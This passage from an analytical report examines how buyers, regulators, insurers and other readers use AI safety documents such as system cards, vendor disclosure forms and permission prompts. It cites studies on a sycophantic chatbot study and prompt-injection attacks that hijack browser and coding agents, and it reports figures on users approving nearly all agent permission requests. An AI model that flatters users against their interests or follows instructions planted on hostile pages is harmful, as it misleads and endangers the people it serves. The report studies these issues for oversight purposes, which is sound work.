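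## Who reads AI safety documents and what they do with them

A safety report that most customers ignore can still matter if someone else reads it and can act on it. The credit card table had one intended reader, a household choosing a card, while documents about an AI agent have several, each with a different decision to make.

| Reader | Decision | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Person installing a browser agent | Which accounts to let it reach | How often hostile web pages take control of it |
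| Company or public agency | Whether to buy it, and with what permissions | Test results for the product as the buyer would set it up |
| Insurer | Whether to cover losses, and at what price | Failure rates and past incidents |
| Regulator | Whether the developer kept its promises | Test dates, thresholds and results |
| Researcher | Whether a result holds up | The code and prompts behind the test |
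| Journalist | How products compare | Results of the same test on rival agents |

A person installing a browser agent is in much the same position as a borrower given a fee notice. The other readers of AI safety documents read them for work, and some can demand more than the developer has published.

### Short cards and full reports

Professional readers struggle with long documents too. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a full report on an AI system's uses, risks and safeguards with a short card that covered the same topics. The 235 American participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each wrote two emails, one using the card and one using the report, to recommend or oppose an imaginary supermarket system. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read license plates in the car park.

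| Participants | Email quality out of 5, report | Email quality out of 5, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who had the report, though their tasks differed slightly. But 42% of the experts and 42% of the developers preferred the report, and some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision.

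Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave high marks for covering risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card set these out in separate sections, so the grades partly measure how easily people could find points to list. An email could earn full marks whether it supported or opposed the system. The experiment therefore shows that a short card helps people argue from the facts, but not that it leads them to better decisions.

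Shortening a document may also affect trust. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and others in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short version.

### A warning that stayed on the screen

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested short, plain notices that were always visible in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They asked 2,610 people to discuss a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners above the chat. The mildest banner identified the chatbot as AI. A stronger one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

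The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But people who saw the stronger banners remained about as sure they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but for people's belief that they were in the right, the margin of error for both stronger banners extends to about 0.2.

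Still, the participants evidently noticed the warning and understood it well enough to think less of the chatbot, so better wording or placement might not have helped much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people still felt understood by the chatbot, or thought the warning applied to somebody else. A general warning that an agent makes mistakes could similarly lower a user's opinion of it without changing which accounts the user connects. None of the banners gave a failure rate, so the study doesn't show whether including one would work better.

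### The length of system cards

Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, has 319 pages and would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page.

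The cards haven't grown longer with every release. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was back to 200-odd pages, and Anthropic opened it with an executive summary. But the cards come out often, so a professional who reads every one faces a version of the accumulation problem that Ben-Shahar and Schneider described for consumers.

Readers can also rely on someone else to read the documents for them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz usually begins his coverage of a new model with its system card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he passed quickly over whatever had changed little since the cards for three earlier Anthropic models. His post on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, runs to about 4,500 words and also concentrates on changes. This saves his readers a lot of time, but they depend on his judgment of what matters, and he assumes they already know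 something about system cards.

A long system card can still leave out what a buyer needs. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes most system cards for describing the model but omitting the rest of the system, including login controls, isolation, security updates and activity logs. The cards it examined also didn't mention security or safety incidents that the developer had fixed.

Information overload is mainly a problem with the few developers that publish a lot. It can't be the reason people don't read about Comet's test results, because Perplexity hasn't published any.

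### Permission requests

Some agents ask the user for approval before they run a command or change a file. The request shows the user safety information just before the action, when a warning should be easiest to notice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

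Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product that replaces these requests. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to the artificial conditions, because they applied throughout.

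However, users don't approve everything automatically. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans appear less often than permission requests and are easier to judge. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

A permission request concerns a single action, and the user has to respond before the agent continues. It contains no failure rate and no comparison with other agents. A system card covers a model's behaviour in general, and a customer can use the product for years without opening it. The 97% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people read system cards, or how carefully. It does suggest that moving safety information onto the screen works only if the information appears rarely enough for people to keep paying attention.

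Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. The AI Agent Index recorded that Claude Code asked for permission by default, but since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but a tired reviewer may do no better than the testers did.

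### What vendors tell public agencies

Business buyers have more reason to read safety documents, and they can ask for information that isn't public. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when American public agencies asked. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, has a FactSheet form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI systems. Kuehnert and colleagues graded 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who had written or used them.

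The vendors described the purpose of their products much better than their performance. Sixteen of the 39 forms earned the top grade for describing intended uses and limits. But 21 forms contained no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. None of the vendors that reported results used a public test dataset. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't interpret without knowing what the vendor tested.

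Older documents also covered evaluations poorly. Liang and co-authors studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Bogucka and colleagues, summarizing research on the platform's cards, report that developers often filled in the training details but neglected evaluations and environmental impact. Vendors in the public-sector study were vague about training data as well. Many had built their products on another company's model, so they didn't know what data it was trained on.

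The interviews suggest that vendors disclosed little mainly because of their own incentives, not because readers were inattentive. If inattention were the main reason, a written request from a paying customer should have produced more. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors feared that competitors would copy their methods. They expected even private correspondence with an agency to become public through records requests. Some used the form to advertise, with phrases such as "revolutionize government operations".

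Readers' limits also played a part, as both vendors and officials said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. One city finance specialist wanted to know whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. Agencies often relied on security certificates instead, which helps explain why so many agent developers publish them.

The forms were still useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor's answer about human review was vague, the agency could ask who did the reviewing and how. One privacy specialist said a vendor had answered honestly, if imperfectly, because it didn't see the form as a trap. Agencies that follow up may know more than the forms show.

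Kuehnert and colleagues didn't track which vendors won contracts, so their study can't show whether a poor form lost a company a sale or a good one helped. One vendor believed that sharing more improved its chances with state and local governments, but that is one person's experience. The study also covers public-sector AI in general, so agents may be different. Private companies and insurers may have more power than a city, since they can make test results a condition of a contract or policy and keep them confidential.

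### What expert readers need

A few expert readers can protect many people who never read the safety documents. If a large customer finds that an agent often follows instructions on hostile web pages, and the developer fixes the fault for everyone, other users benefit too. Journalists and regulators can also act on behalf of people who have never heard of a system card. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures of training data for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to consumers. A full disclosure would overwhelm most customers.

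Such readers need results they can compare. Shen and colleagues propose a common format and a single website where every company files its information. A comparison that Anthropic published alongside its permission data suggests that comparable results are possible for agents. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex in its equivalent mode.

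The test also shows that a developer will publish safety results when they help sell its product. But Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a new version of its safeguards before the results appeared. The test left out the protections that both companies build into their own browser extensions. Buyers would get a fairer comparison if an independent organisation ran the same attacks on every major agent and repeated them after each update.

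Experts also need enough detail to repeat a test, because even they can disagree about what a company has disclosed. Wan and colleagues report that pairs of researchers scoring the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave different scores to 138 of 1,300 items before discussing them. The researchers were judging only whether a disclosure met a written standard. Judging whether a result is correct is harder, and without the code and prompts an outsider has to take the developer's word for it.

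Even correct and comparable information achieves little if nobody can act on it. When the Food and Drug Administration checked a random sample of American food products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, even though food labels have a standard format and the agencies that oversee them employ many scientists. Shen and colleagues report that the agency later gave up random checks and won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. For AI, they recommend putting one agency clearly in charge, with enough money to investigate and penalties that match the harm.

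Competitors can do some of the checking. The juice company POM Wonderful challenged Coca-Cola's pomegranate claims in court under a federal law that lets businesses sue over a rival's misleading statements. A rival agent developer would have the skill to check a safety claim and a commercial reason to do so, though it would probably ignore faults that its own product shared.

### AI tools as readers

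A customer who won't read 319 pages could ask an AI model to find the relevant paragraph. Mowshowitz already advises confused readers to ask Fable, Opus or Sol. The first two are Anthropic models, so a reader who follows this advice may ask Fable to explain a document about its own safety.

Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent as a researcher while they compiled the transparency index. The agent, built on Claude 4, and the human team separately searched the same kinds of sources for public information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the team found information that the agent had missed on 8. The agent's count was higher for five of the six companies, and for Alibaba both counts were 16.

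The agent did best at finding information about how companies distribute and monitor their models, which is scattered across many pages. On training data and computing power, it added almost nothing to the team's findings and missed up to eight items per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because finding such information requires reading a few long documents closely, which is also what a system card requires. The experiment dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

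The team mostly erred by overlooking information. The agent did that too, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. Staufer and colleagues also combined AI tools with human judgment. Language models helped them find 95 candidate agents, which the researchers narrowed to 30, and GPT-5.2 screened the finished entries for possible errors.

AI tools can therefore ease overload, especially for readers who check the answers against the original page, but they can't recover a result that a developer never published. A tool asked for Comet's failure rate might return Perplexity's general research on prompt injection, which doesn't answer the question. A layperson would be less likely than Wan's team to notice this.

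These tools might still change what developers choose to publish. In the earlier worked example, no developer publishes if four-fifths of buyers ignore safety documents, but most would publish if AI tools reduced that share to half. But attackers and plaintiffs' lawyers can use the same tools to search for weaknesses. If that raised the cost of publishing from 10 to 25, once again no developer would publish.

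Making safety documents easier to read also doesn't provide results for tests that the developer never ran. To get those results, a buyer would have to use an AI tool to attack the agent and count the failures.
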